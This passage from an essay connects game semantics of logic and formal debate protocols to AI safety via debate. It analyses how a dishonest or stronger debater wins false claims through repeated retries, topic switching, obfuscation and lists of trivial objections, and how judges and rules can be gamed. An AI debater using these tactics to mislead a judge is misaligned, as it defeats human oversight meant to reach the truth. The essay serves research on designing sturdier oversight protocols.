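Alice's second example about √2 worked because she took it from Bob's objection. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Thierry Coquand built a game for classical logic around this kind of revision. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) restates the game and adds a case in which the freedom to revise lets a player win while defending a false claim.

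In this game, Alice claims that something exists and may change her choice after seeing Bob's reply. As in the looser version of Lorenzen's game, only she can go back to earlier challenges. Coquand (1993) calls these rules "rather unfair" to Bob in *A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic*. Unlike Lorenzen's game, this one ends in calculations anyone can check, such as whether one number is larger than another.

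### Learning from a refutation

Suppose f assigns a whole number, 0 or more, to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Alice claims that f has a lowest value, and Bob asks where it is. If she can answer only once, no program can choose the right answer for every f, because a lower value may always lie further along. With re-defence, she can start by answering 0. If Bob names a number where f is lower, she switches to that number. Each switch lowers the value by at least 1, and it can't go below 0, so Bob must eventually run out of objections.

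Coquand's 2026 note uses this strategy in a different debate, about finding a u where f stops falling, so that f(u) is no larger than f(u + 1). Bob doesn't know such a u, but he could get one from Alice's lowest value, since the next value can't be lower. In Coquand's example, f(0) = 10, f(1) = 8, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 27. Move 0 is Alice's claim that a lowest value exists.

| Move | Player | What the player says | Move it answers |
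|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Where is the lowest value? | 0 |
| 2 | Alice | At 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Bob | No, f(1) = 8 is lower than f(0) = 10 | 2 |
| 4 | Alice | At 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Bob | No, f(2) = 3 is lower than f(1) = 8 | 4 |
| 6 | Alice | At 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Bob | f(3) = 27 is not lower than f(2) = 3, so u = 2 | None (this settles the question) |

Alice answers move 1 three times. Under the once-only rule she would have been stuck with 0, and Bob would not have found u.

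The debate settles its question without finding the lowest value. Coquand points out that f(4) might be 0, in which case Alice's last answer is wrong. Bob had no reason to look at f(4), because he only needed to compare f(2) and f(3). His conclusion, u = 2, is correct whatever the later values are.

How far an onlooker can trust the winner's answer therefore depends on the kind of claim. The logician Stefano Berardi explains the difference in his lecture slides (*A 4-hours Course in Recursive Game Theory for Classical Arithmetic*, 2014). If Alice claims that some number passes a test anyone can run, she can win only by naming a number that passes. If her number has to hold up against infinitely many others, she may win with a wrong one because Bob missed the counterexample. Anyone can check Bob's u but not Alice's lowest value, yet her wrong answer can still lead to a right u.

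Coquand's 2009 slides, also titled *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic*, describe Alice's first move as a guess that she improves by learning from her surroundings, which here are Bob's objections. *Interactive Realizers and Monads* (2010) likewise treats going back as learning by trial and error. Each objection shows Alice that her answer is wrong and gives her a better one.

### Leaving a challenge and coming back

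Sometimes Alice needs to leave a challenge unanswered for a while. Another of Coquand's examples from 1993 is the claim that a function either has a ceiling, meaning a number its values never exceed, or has none. Alice starts by saying it has none, and Bob challenges her to find a value above, say, 100. She could search for one, but if none exists, she would search forever.

So she changes her mind and says that 100 is a ceiling. This is a topic switch, since she hasn't answered his challenge. Bob now has to find a value above 100 or lose. If he replies that f(7) = 130, Alice returns to his original challenge and answers it with 7. She wins either way, after going back at most twice.

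This works only if Bob's original challenge still stands. If Alice's switch had cancelled it, he could now ask for a value above 1,000, and she would be no closer to an answer. Some versions of the game do cancel it. Under a rule logicians call 1-backtracking, a player who goes back permanently erases the later moves. Alice can win the lowest-value game under this rule because she never needs an abandoned answer again, but in the ceiling game she does.

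Aschieri (2015), in *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking*, ranks strategies by how much backtracking they allow. At level 1 a player can abandon an answer, at level 2 the player can also reverse that change, and so on. Aschieri proved that the longest possible debate between two strategies of limited size depends on the lower of their levels. If both players are at level 5, the bound is a tower of six exponentials, a number far too large to write out. If one player stays at level 1, the bound drops to a single exponential, whatever the other player's level.

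One debater can therefore rule out the most extreme debate lengths by never reviving an abandoned answer. A real debate would still need its own length limit, because even a single exponential grows quickly (2 to the power 20 is more than a million).

### Winning a false claim by persistence

Being able to go back lets a player win games that would otherwise take far more computing power. *Games with 1-backtracking* (Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi, 2010) shows that an ordinary computer program that can go back can win exactly the games that a player who can't go back could win with, roughly, the added ability to tell whether any given program will ever stop running, which no program can do in general.

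Berardi presents going back as a way to help the weaker side. In his games, Alice has to follow a program while her opponent has no computing limits, and going back makes up for the difference. But what happens if Alice is already the stronger player?

*The Verifier-Falsifier Games with Restrictions on Computational Complexity of Strategies* (Soloviev, 2022) gives an example that Coquand discusses in his 2026 note. Alice claims that, for some x, f(x) is at least as large as every number. This is false for any f, because f(x) + 1 is always larger. Soloviev takes f to be the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. Bob can use only programs that fix the number of repetitions before each loop begins, and no such program can produce numbers that grow as fast as f.

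Alice tries x = 0, then 1, then 2 and so on. Bob can refute many of these attempts, but his replies grow too slowly, so he eventually names a number no larger than f(x) and Alice wins.

The same effect appears in a smaller version where f(x) = 2ˣ and Bob can only answer attempt x with x² + 10.

| Alice's x | f(x) | Bob's reply | Does Bob refute her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
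| 2 | 4 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | Yes |
| 5 | 32 | 35 | Yes |
| 6 | 64 | 46 | No |

At x = 6, Bob needed to say 65 or more, but his formula gave 46. A better formula would only delay his defeat. If he replied with x² + 1,000, his number would be large enough at x = 10 (1,100 against 1,024) but too small at x = 11 (1,121 against 2,048).

Without re-defence, Alice would have to guess Bob's limit in one move. Her 6 beats the first version of Bob but loses to the second, who would answer 1,036. Whatever number she picks, some version of Bob has a big enough reply. In Soloviev's original example, Alice is certain to win if she can go back. If she can't, neither player has a winning strategy, because she has no safe number and he has no formula that beats all of hers.

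Soloviev also proved a more general result. Suppose a stronger player, Alice, can list all the strategies that a weaker opponent, Bob, might use, and knows how to beat each one. Alice guesses that Bob is using the first strategy on the list and plays to beat it. If he makes a move she didn't predict, she returns to the start and guesses the next strategy. She wins by the time she reaches the right guess, though she may never know which strategy he was using. This works even if Bob takes her earlier attempts into account.

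Going back to an earlier challenge doesn't have this effect when neither player has a computing limit. Soloviev cites a theorem by Denis Bonnay that, in this case, the same player has a winning strategy whether or not going back is allowed. To be sure of winning with the false claim, Alice needs both the right to keep retrying and an opponent who can't compute the right replies.

### Who is responsible when a debate never ends?

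If Bob could calculate powers of two, he would answer every x with f(x) + 1. Alice would never win, but she could carry on forever. Berardi's rules make her lose such an endless game, on the grounds that she is changing her answer only to waste time and avoid defeat. It is simple to decide who is responsible when only Alice can go back, but less obvious when both players can.

Coquand's 2026 note includes a debate in which both do. In plain terms, Alice makes the contradictory claim that there is an endless row of 0s and 1s in which every place holds a 0 and some place holds a 1. To defend it, she describes a row, Bob names a place in it, and she names another. She needs Bob's place to hold a 0 and hers to hold a 1.

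Bob can lose if he can't go back and looks at only the first thousand places of each row. Suppose Alice offers rows that start with more and more 0s, followed by 1s. Once a row starts with a thousand 0s, Bob can't tell it from the later ones, so he names the same place for all of them. Eventually one of her rows has 0s past that place, and she wins by pointing to a 1 further along.

If Bob can go back, he doesn't need to search the row. He names place 0, waits for Alice to point to a 1, then goes back and names that place instead. He learns from her reply, as she learned from his in the debate about the lowest value. Alice then offers another row, and the debate never ends. Move 0 is again her opening claim, and the places are numbered from 0.

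| Move | Player | What the player says | Move it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | The row is 1111... | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | Place 0 holds a 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | The row is 0111... | 0 |
| 4 | Bob | Look at place 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Alice | That is a 0, and place 1 holds a 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Bob | Then place 1 is not a 0 | 3 |
| 7 | Alice | The row is 0011... | 0 |
| 8 | Bob | Look at place 0 | 7 |
| 9 | Alice | That is a 0, and place 2 holds a 1 | 8 |
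| 10 | Bob | Then place 2 is not a 0 | 7 |

Both players repeatedly go back to earlier moves, so going back doesn't by itself show who is responsible for an endless debate. Coquand showed that any endless debate contains an endless chain of moves linked in a particular way. Berardi refined this by showing that the whole record divides into a chain of blocks in only one way, and that this chain identifies exactly one player as responsible. Each block runs from a move to a reply to that move, and the next block starts immediately afterwards.

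Coquand doesn't say who is responsible in this debate, but we can work out from the table that Alice is. After the opening claim, the blocks are moves 1 to 2, 3 to 6, 7 to 10 and so on. Each starts with a new row from Alice and ends with the objection that defeats it. The debate continues because she keeps replacing defeated answers.

To use this result, a judge would only need to number the moves and record which earlier move each one answers, without understanding the arguments. In *Interaction Sequences*, Coquand found it surprising that this information alone was enough to prove when debates must end. But the result requires each move to answer exactly one earlier move, and a paragraph of ordinary argument may answer several or none.

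A more serious difficulty is that the theorem applies only to endless debates. The same method divides a finite record into blocks, but it always picks out the player whose turn is next. If the debate above stopped after move 5, the method would pick out Bob, who was about to refute Alice's row. A judge of a real debate could treat a long run of defeated answers to the same challenge as a warning sign, but could not use the theorem to decide the case.

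A player's responsibility for an endless debate also doesn't show that their claim is false. Alice could correctly claim that f has a lowest value and then switch between 0 and 1 forever. She would be responsible because she played badly.

### When should AI debaters be able to go back?

What follows for AI debate is an inference from the mathematics, and no one has shown it by experiment.

Re-defence is safest when the debater who uses it is no stronger than the one who has to refute each new answer. Two copies of the same AI model have the same general ability, but one may have a much harder job in a particular debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a dishonest debater can use little computation to build an argument whose flaw the honest one can't feasibly find. It presents a protocol in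 which, under certain stability assumptions, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. Without a guarantee like this, developers may not notice that one side is overmatched. Soloviev observes that unequal rules are easy to control, while a difference in computing power is harder to detect.

A limit on retries removes Alice's certain win in Soloviev's game. If she has ten attempts, a Bob with a list of ten large enough replies can defeat them all. She might still guess luckily and beat a particular Bob. But a limit can also hurt an honest debater. With only one retry, Alice would have stopped at 1 in the debate about the lowest value, and Bob would not have found u.

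The right limit therefore depends on the question. In that debate, Alice could say in advance that she would need at most ten changes, because f(0) = 10 and each change lowers the value by at least 1. She could not give such a number for the false claim, since every x is wrong. A protocol could require a debater to justify extra retries in this way, although few arguments in ordinary language involve anything so easy to count.

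Withdrawn answers also need to stay on the record, along with the challenges that defeated them. In Berardi's games, a player who goes back hides the intervening moves from the opponent. This helps the mathematics, because each player can then play as if the other never backtracks, but it would mislead a judge. The last exchange in the powers-of-two game, 64 against 46, looks good for Alice. The full record shows that Bob refuted her six times and that she moved on to the next number each time, whatever he said.

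A dishonest debater can also build new answers on the opponent's objections, so a judge who looks for such answers can be misled. After Bob's first reply of 10, Alice could choose 10 as her next x. Bob's formula would then give 110, while f(10) is 1,024, so she would win with a false claim on her second attempt. The falling values in the debate about the lowest value are a better sign of progress, because they also limit how often she can change her answer.

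## How can a protocol keep track of what has not been answered?

A record of defeated answers helps a judge only if it shows which challenge each answer addressed. With an ordinary transcript, the judge has to work this out, and OpenAI's judges lost track even with the text in front of them. In Prakken's 2005 framework, the debaters supply this information. With every move after the opening claim, a debater must name one earlier move by the other player and either attack it or surrender to it.

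"Attack" has a broad meaning here. Bob attacks Alice's claim by asking her to support it, and she attacks his question by giving a reason. She surrenders by withdrawing the claim, and he surrenders by conceding it. In the table, a premise is a reason an argument rests on.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Ask why | Give an argument | Withdraw the claim |
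| Argument | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concession or withdrawal | None | None |

A debater doesn't have to reply to the latest move, so the moves in a debate form a tree as well as a sequence. If Bob makes three attacks on one of Alice's arguments, each attack starts a branch that the debaters can continue separately. Open challenges have no reply below them, so a program could list them all without understanding the subject.

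The reply requirement already blocks one of Alice's evasions in the dispute about primes. When Bob asks why there are five primes up to 10, even Prakken's loosest protocol doesn't let her respond by listing 11, 13, 17 and 19. Bob hasn't challenged her count for the upper half, so the list doesn't answer any move he has made.

### How strict should the rules on replies be?

The framework leaves three choices to whoever writes the protocol. The first is whether a debater may reply to a move only once, which is the once-only half of the answer-latest rule, or may try several replies, which permits re-defence. The second is whether a turn contains one move or several. The third is whether replies are immediate or delayed. With immediate replies, the turn passes as soon as the speaker gets ahead, so the other debater has to respond at once. With delayed replies, the speaker can carry on, and a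 debater can postpone a reply, perhaps forever.

Prakken thinks the strictest combination may be best when time and resources are short, because it stops the players from wasting them. When there is more time, he would let them explore alternatives and return to earlier choices. Designers may also have to turn unwritten conventions, such as not challenging everything, into rules when the players are software. People often follow these conventions, but Prakken expects self-interested software to search every possibility for a way to avoid losing. This applies well to language models trained to win debates, although he wrote it long before there were any.

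Strict rules can also shut out a good argument. Suppose Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that airbags sometimes go off without cause, and Paul answers that his can't, because a mechanic has disconnected it. Olga now has a much better objection to his original argument, since a disconnected airbag can't protect anyone. But she has already used her one reply to that argument, and the new objection doesn't contradict his latest answer, so a one-reply rule prevents her from raising it. Prakken describes the general pattern, in which a player's later answer supplies the premise that defeats an earlier argument. A one-reply rule would protect a dishonest debater who does this.

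### Working out who is ahead

Prakken marks each claim, question and argument as "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, and otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. Anyone can work out the marks by starting at the ends of the branches and going back to the opening claim. The player who made that claim is ahead if it is in, and behind if it is out.

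The next table applies this to Paul and Olga's original conversation. Conceding a premise doesn't surrender the argument that uses it, so moves 4 and 6 change nothing.

| Move | Player | What the player says | Replies to | Moves that are now in | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul | My car is safe | None | 1 | Paul |
| 2 | Olga | Why is it safe? | 1 | 2 | Olga |
| 3 | Paul | Because it has an airbag | 2 | 1, 3 | Paul |
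| 4 | Olga | It does have an airbag | 3 | 1, 3 | Paul |
| 5 | Olga | But newspapers report airbags going off without cause, so it isn't safe | 3 | 2, 5 | Olga |
| 6 | Paul | Newspapers do report that | 5 | 2, 5 | Olga |
| 7 | Paul | But newspapers are unreliable about technology | 5 | 1, 3, 7 | Paul |
| 8 | Olga | It still isn't safe, because its top speed is very high | 3 | 2, 7, 8 | Olga |

After move 8, Paul's airbag argument faces two attacks. The newspaper attack is out because he has answered it. The speed attack is in, and one such attack is enough to put his argument out. That leaves Olga's question at move 2 without a successful answer, so his opening claim is out as well.

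Olga never replied to Paul's point about newspapers, so it is still in and the tree shows it as unanswered. But it can't help Paul while Olga's argument about speed stands. If he defeats that argument, perhaps by showing that the car has a speed limiter, he is ahead again. Olga must then answer the point about newspapers or find another attack.

The marks show only what the debaters have answered so far. In Prakken's formal system, a logic decides whether a counterargument is strong enough to count, but in ordinary language a person or a model has to decide. Prakken proved that the marks agree with the logic if neither player surrenders and the players have made every counterargument that their combined premises allow. Real debaters miss arguments, so one can be ahead because the other overlooked a counterargument.

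### A test for changing the subject

Prakken's relevance rule uses the marks to decide which moves are legal. An attack is relevant if it changes the mark on the opening claim. A surrender is relevant if an attack in the same place would have been relevant. The player who is behind always has the turn and may make relevant surrenders, then one relevant attack. That attack puts them ahead and passes the turn to the other player.

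Olga's argument about speed passes the test because it changes Paul's opening claim from in to out. Pointing out another fault in the newspaper story would have had no clear purpose, because the story was her own argument and Paul had already defeated it. The framework would not allow it either, because players can't reply to their own moves. The relevance rule deals with less obvious cases, such as attacks on an answer that the other player has abandoned.

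When Alice goes back to her list of primes and replaces 9 with 1, her re-defence is relevant because it puts her ahead again. Bob must then attack the new list and may not attack the old one again, since it is already defeated. The rule therefore lets Alice try again and requires Bob to address her current answer.

Under this rule, every completed attack leaves the speaker ahead. If a debate stopped after a fixed number of turns, whoever spoke last would usually win, so the marks alone aren't enough to decide such a debate.

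The one-attack limit doesn't suit debates where each side must answer a whole speech at once, as in a parliament. For these, Prakken offers a weaker test, which requires an attack to give the speaker a new way to win or remove one of the opponent's. Bob could then question both of Alice's counts in one turn. After answering about the upper half, Alice would still be behind, and she would keep the turn until she had also answered about the lower half.

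Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, a 1995 model of how the parties to a lawsuit identify the issues for trial, is more demanding. As Prakken describes it, the game sorts moves into open, conceded and denied. On each turn a player must respond to every open move that is still relevant, but can reply to each only once. A player can also dispute a challenge to a claim, which leaves that claim for the trial to settle. This gives a player without an immediate answer an alternative to evasion that the rules allow, and keeps the disagreement on the record.

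All these tests depend only on the structure of the debate, not its content. Prakken's example "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could pass his relevance test. Similarly, Alice could say that there are five primes up to 10 because 11, 13, 17 and 19 are prime. She is still switching topics, but she has to present the switch as an answer to Bob's question. Bob can then attack the missing connection directly, although this uses one of his moves.

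Carrara, Mancini and colleagues propose a game that does check content. They represent a topic as a set, and a sentence is on topic only if everything it is about falls inside that set. If the sentence under discussion is off topic, the game ends in a draw. If a debate protocol applied this rule to every reply, a losing debater could get a draw by changing the subject. Someone would also have to decide what each sentence was about.

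The reply requirement can also hinder honest questioning. In one of Prakken's examples, a witness says they were at home with the suspect on a particular day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and then whether all students are away in the summer. The framework can't accommodate the first two questions, because they don't attack anything yet and naming their target would warn the witness.

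The tree can also fail to register contradictions. If Alice uses the same premise in two branches and withdraws it in one, her argument in the other branch still stands, and she can keep defending the premise there. Prakken suggests adding a rule that lets players support only claims they are still committed to.

### Settling the latest claim first

Olga can leave the newspapers unresolved under Prakken's relevance rule, but not in the Grounded Discussion Game. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses this game to explain the results of formal arguments in plain English. The proponent claims that something has to be the case. The opponent replies that something else can be the case, and this reply must attack the proponent's most recent unconceded claim. The opponent concedes a claim after retracting every argument against it, and retracts an argument after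 conceding a claim that defeats it.

When Paul says that newspapers are unreliable, Olga can't move on to the car's speed. She must attack his point about newspapers or, if no argument against it exists, concede it and retract her newspaper argument. Once she has done that, Paul's most recent unconceded claim is that the car is safe, so she can attack it with her best argument, the one about speed.

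This differs from the answer-latest rule in Lorenzen's games, because Olga may attack the same claim more than once. The discussion also ends once the players have used an argument twice, and Paul wins only if Olga has conceded the main argument, so he can't win by repeating arguments. He has a winning strategy exactly when his argument belongs to the "grounded extension", which is roughly the set of arguments a cautious reasoner would accept.

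That guarantee assumes a fixed set of arguments and attacks. The main example from Bowers and colleagues, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, has 77 arguments and 24 attacks. A conventional program works out which arguments succeed, and a language model only answers questions and translates users' edits into formal statements. A live debate has no complete list of arguments, and Olga could almost always find something more to say about newspapers. The rule would also let Paul choose what they argue about, since Olga would have to dispute his latest claim or concede it. In a short debate, she might never get to discuss the car's speed.

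### What should silence count as?

Under Prakken's marks, an unanswered attack counts against the debater who faces it. Similarly, in competitive debating, an argument that the other side never answers is called "dropped" and counts as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for student debates, tells judges to treat a dropped or poorly answered argument as valid even if they disagree with it.

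The convention removes the benefit of ignoring a question. It also limits the influence of the judge's own opinions, which may seem useful in AI debate because the judge knows less than the debaters. But a student tournament only has to produce a fair winner, while developers want the judge to reach the truth. Under this convention, the judge would have to accept a false claim if an honest debater ran out of space before answering it.

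The main objection to the convention is that it rewards debaters for raising many weak points. A false claim made in one sentence may take a paragraph to refute. In American policy debate, speakers talk at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible, which *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes as a way of gaming the rules. Critics of school debating have also complained about speakers who read prepared lists of trivial objections, hoping their opponents will run out of time and miss one. An AI debater could produce such a list with very little computation.

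One reply is that a dropped argument should count only if it matters. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in the Public Forum format generally accept a dropped argument, but the debater still has to explain why it matters. Judges in the World Schools and British Parliamentary formats don't always accept it. Developers can give an AI judge similar instructions. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires the judge to note each dropped argument and consider whether it significantly weakens the side that dropped it. This makes long lists of trivial points less useful, but a weak judge may not know which points are trivial.

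A protocol can instead limit how many points a debater raises. Prakken's strong relevance rule allows only one attack per turn, so Alice never faces a list of ten challenges, but the debate is slower.

The instructions for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) allow debaters to ignore an objection, but let the challenger choose whether to keep raising important objections that remain unanswered. A debater who raises many weak points then has to use more words to repeat them. But an honest debater with one good question also has to use more words to repeat it, as happened in OpenAI's free-text debates.

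A protocol should also treat an argument as unanswered only if the other debater had a chance to answer it. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a debate researcher proposes that every argument either appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to a new development. This would prevent debaters from saving an objection they could have raised earlier for the end, when nobody can answer it.

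*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a language-model debater that updates a tree of claims after every speech. It marks each claim as proposed or attacked, adds a branch for each attack, and uses the tree to choose its next response. If a debater with this kind of record doesn't answer a challenge, it is less likely to have simply forgotten it. It may have no answer, or it may have decided that the point wasn't worth the space.

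### Does a different point count as an answer?

A debater without an answer will usually say something else, and the judge has to decide whether it counts as an answer. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied this problem in *Debates and Decisions* by asking students a few questions and building a mathematical model.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later account of the work, gives the example of two people who disagree about a new band in front of a friend. One praises the musician on the far left. The other can reply that the musician next to him was terrible, or that the musician fourth from the left was terrible. About 66% of the students asked thought the reply about the nearer musician was more persuasive, although each reply criticises just one musician.

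The 2001 paper reports similar results from small, informal tests. Half of 38 students chose to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, rather than in Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the evidence to counter was about Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. To counter a report that one television channel was better on Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred a report about Wednesday to one about Thursday. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people take a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one.

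Their model shows that this suspicion can be reasonable. Five facts bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to favour either side. The listener wants to side with the majority of the facts but can't see them, while two debaters can see them all. The opener reveals one fact that favours their side, and the responder then does the same. Neither can lie, and a debater who says nothing loses. The listener decides in advance which replies will count as answers.

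There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If the listener accepted any reply as an answer, the responder would win whenever at least one fact was on their side. The listener would then be wrong in the 15 cases where three or four facts favour the opener. Accepting no replies would also produce 15 mistakes, all in the opener's favour. Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that produces only three mistakes, and proved that no rule for this kind of debate can do better.

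| Fact the opener reveals | Facts that count as an answer | Facts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Suppose the opener reveals fact 1 and the responder replies with fact 3. The responder would have used fact 2 if it had favoured their side, so the listener can infer that it favours the opener. Facts 1 and 2 then favour the opener, fact 3 favours the responder, and facts 4 and 5 are unknown. In three of the four possible combinations of facts 4 and 5, the opener has the majority. The listener is therefore right to reject the reply, even though it is true and counts as much as the opener's fact.

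The result depends on who replies to whom. If the opener reveals fact 3 and the responder replies with fact 1, the opener wins again. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule contains a pair of facts like this, neither of which answers the other. A judge who only counted the points on each side would miss this, but could see it in a record that links each reply to its target.

Letting one debater respond to the other also helps a little. The best rule produces four mistakes if a single debater reveals two facts, and an average of five if the two debaters each reveal one fact at the same time. But the rule in the table would be hard to explain to a judge. If the five facts are arranged in a line and the rule can be based only on which facts are neighbours, the best rule requires the responder to answer with a neighbouring fact, and it produces five mistakes.

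Any such rule will sometimes punish an honest debater. If facts 1 and 2 favour the opener and the other three favour the responder, the responder should win. But when the opener reveals fact 1, only fact 2 would count as an answer, and it also favours the opener, so the responder loses. Olga could lose in the same way if a judge refused to hear about the car's speed because the conversation was about airbags. The model also gives the opener no chance to reply again and rules out lying, so its numbers don't carry over to AI debate. In AI debate too, though, a true statement on a neighbouring subject can be evidence that the debater had no direct answer.

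### A trial with people and language models

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had people and language models debate under a loose protocol adapted from Prakken's 2006 survey. Their platform, PERSUASIO, lets debaters make several moves a turn, reply to a move more than once, and delay their replies. Debaters write up to five ordinary sentences at a time. A language model labels each sentence as a claim, a request for reasons, a reason, a neutral question, a concession or a withdrawal, and keeps a list of what each debater is committed to.

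A debater may answer a request for reasons with a reason, a claim or a withdrawal, but not with a neutral question. This rules out replies like "What do you mean by the density varying?", which appeared in OpenAI's iceberg debate. But the labels are crude, because the instructions class any question containing "why" as a request for reasons. A dismissive "Why does that matter?" therefore counts as a new challenge to the other side. Debaters also don't have to reply immediately, so they can leave a challenge unanswered for the whole debate.

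Robinson and colleagues held 192 debates about British government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model set-ups: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions (alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team with access to a database of political arguments). Models debated each other in 144 debates, a person debated a model in 36, and people debated each other in 12. A debater won only if the opponent conceded the winner's opening claim or withdrew their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw.

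The researchers measured how persuasive the debaters seemed by showing pairs of excerpts to 3,234 people, who made 9,702 judgements. All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students. In the ranking based on wins and losses, however, a student who had come 15th for perceived persuasiveness came first, and the two set-ups that had led on that measure came 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues write that people took six of the top ten places under the formal rules, although their published ranking lists five.

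They conclude that sounding persuasive differs from arguing well, and that people remained competitive at the latter. The full ranking is less favourable to people, because students also filled all eight of the bottom places and their average position was about 14th, compared with 8th for the model set-ups. The models therefore did better on average by both measures, though their lead was smaller under the formal rules. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

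Neither ranking shows who answered the challenges. The people judging persuasiveness saw only four consecutive turns of each debate, so they could easily miss a question that a debater had ignored earlier. The formal ranking has a more serious weakness, which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, because the debaters themselves decided whether they had lost. A model that conceded readily would fall in the ranking even if it argued well, and one that refused to concede would rise. The models' instructions also ranked concessions and withdrawals as the least persuasive moves and claims as the most persuasive, which gave them a reason not to concede.

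A debater that never conceded could therefore ignore every challenge and still at least draw. Prakken described this problem in 2005, and his marks address it by counting a debater as behind even if the debater doesn't admit it. PERSUASIO doesn't use the marks to choose a winner. Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing their results with the verdicts of a separate, neutral model.

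## Does confining the debate to one claim stop topic switching?

PERSUASIO lets debaters leave a challenge unanswered, which OpenAI's team had already tried to prevent in 2019. When their free-text debates failed, Barnes and colleagues wrote rules for a *recursive debate*, in which each round deals only with one disputed claim from the round before. A round has five steps:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
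2. Both write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four supporting claims and has to fit into 250 characters, including the claim or objection it supports.
3. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can dispute one claim, or say that the claims don't support the conclusion even if they are true.
4. Each debater concedes or contests every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
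5. One contested objection becomes the only topic of the next round.

The debate ends when it reaches the depth limit (a maximum number of rounds) or when no contested objections are left. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate. The judge may look at earlier rounds to understand the last one, but they don't count towards the verdict.

The fourth step is the main defence against evasion. Alice has to concede or contest an objection, which commits her to a position either way, so she can't answer it with more questions.

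### Following the false claim down

In the dispute about primes, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes from 6 to 10 | There is 1 |

In the first round, Alice supports her total of 9 with her counts for the two halves, and Bob objects to the count for the lower half. If she concedes that it should be 4, her counts add up to 8, not 9. If she contests, the second round is about the numbers up to 10, and she can no longer use her list for the upper half. By the third round she has to name two primes from 6 to 10, but 7 is the only one.

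One exposed falsehood is enough to decide the debate. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her supporting claims is false or the claims don't support the conclusion. Either way, Bob can raise a true objection. If she contests it, she has to defend another false position, usually a narrower one, and Bob can object again. An honest debater can avoid this by supporting a true conclusion with true claims. Barnes and colleagues therefore tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught in a clear lie should lose however good the rest of their case looks. Looking for a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole cases.

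However, the rules also disadvantage honest debaters who argue badly. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano sketched an honest argument about icebergs that had more than 20 parts. They noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular part, because they hadn't thought hard enough about how to support it. The debater would need to go back and rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, but a recursive debate doesn't allow this kind of re-defence once the topic has moved on.

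### What could a weak judge decide with perfect debaters?

In their mathematical analysis, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that, with perfect play, debate before such a judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

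The proof treats a debate as a chain of moves. If Alice can show the judge one piece of evidence, the judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that survives every possible reply. Each further move allows a harder kind of question, and a polynomial number of moves is enough to settle every question in PSPACE. Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner by trying every possible transcript in turn, reusing the same memory.

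Confining the debate to one claim can save the judge a lot of work. In the prime-counting game, Bob keeps picking the half of the range where Alice is wrong. If the range contains about a billion numbers, 30 halvings narrow it to one number. The judge only has to check some additions and subtractions, and then test whether that number is prime.

Neither player ever takes back a move in this game, so perfect players can reach all of PSPACE without re-defence. But the theorem only shows which player would win with perfect play, and training may never produce players that good. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says it is tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research on oversight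 should focus on learning instead.

### What happens to the other objections?

Recursive debate and the answer-latest rule both stop Alice from going back to improve an old answer, but they differ in what happens to her other open challenges.

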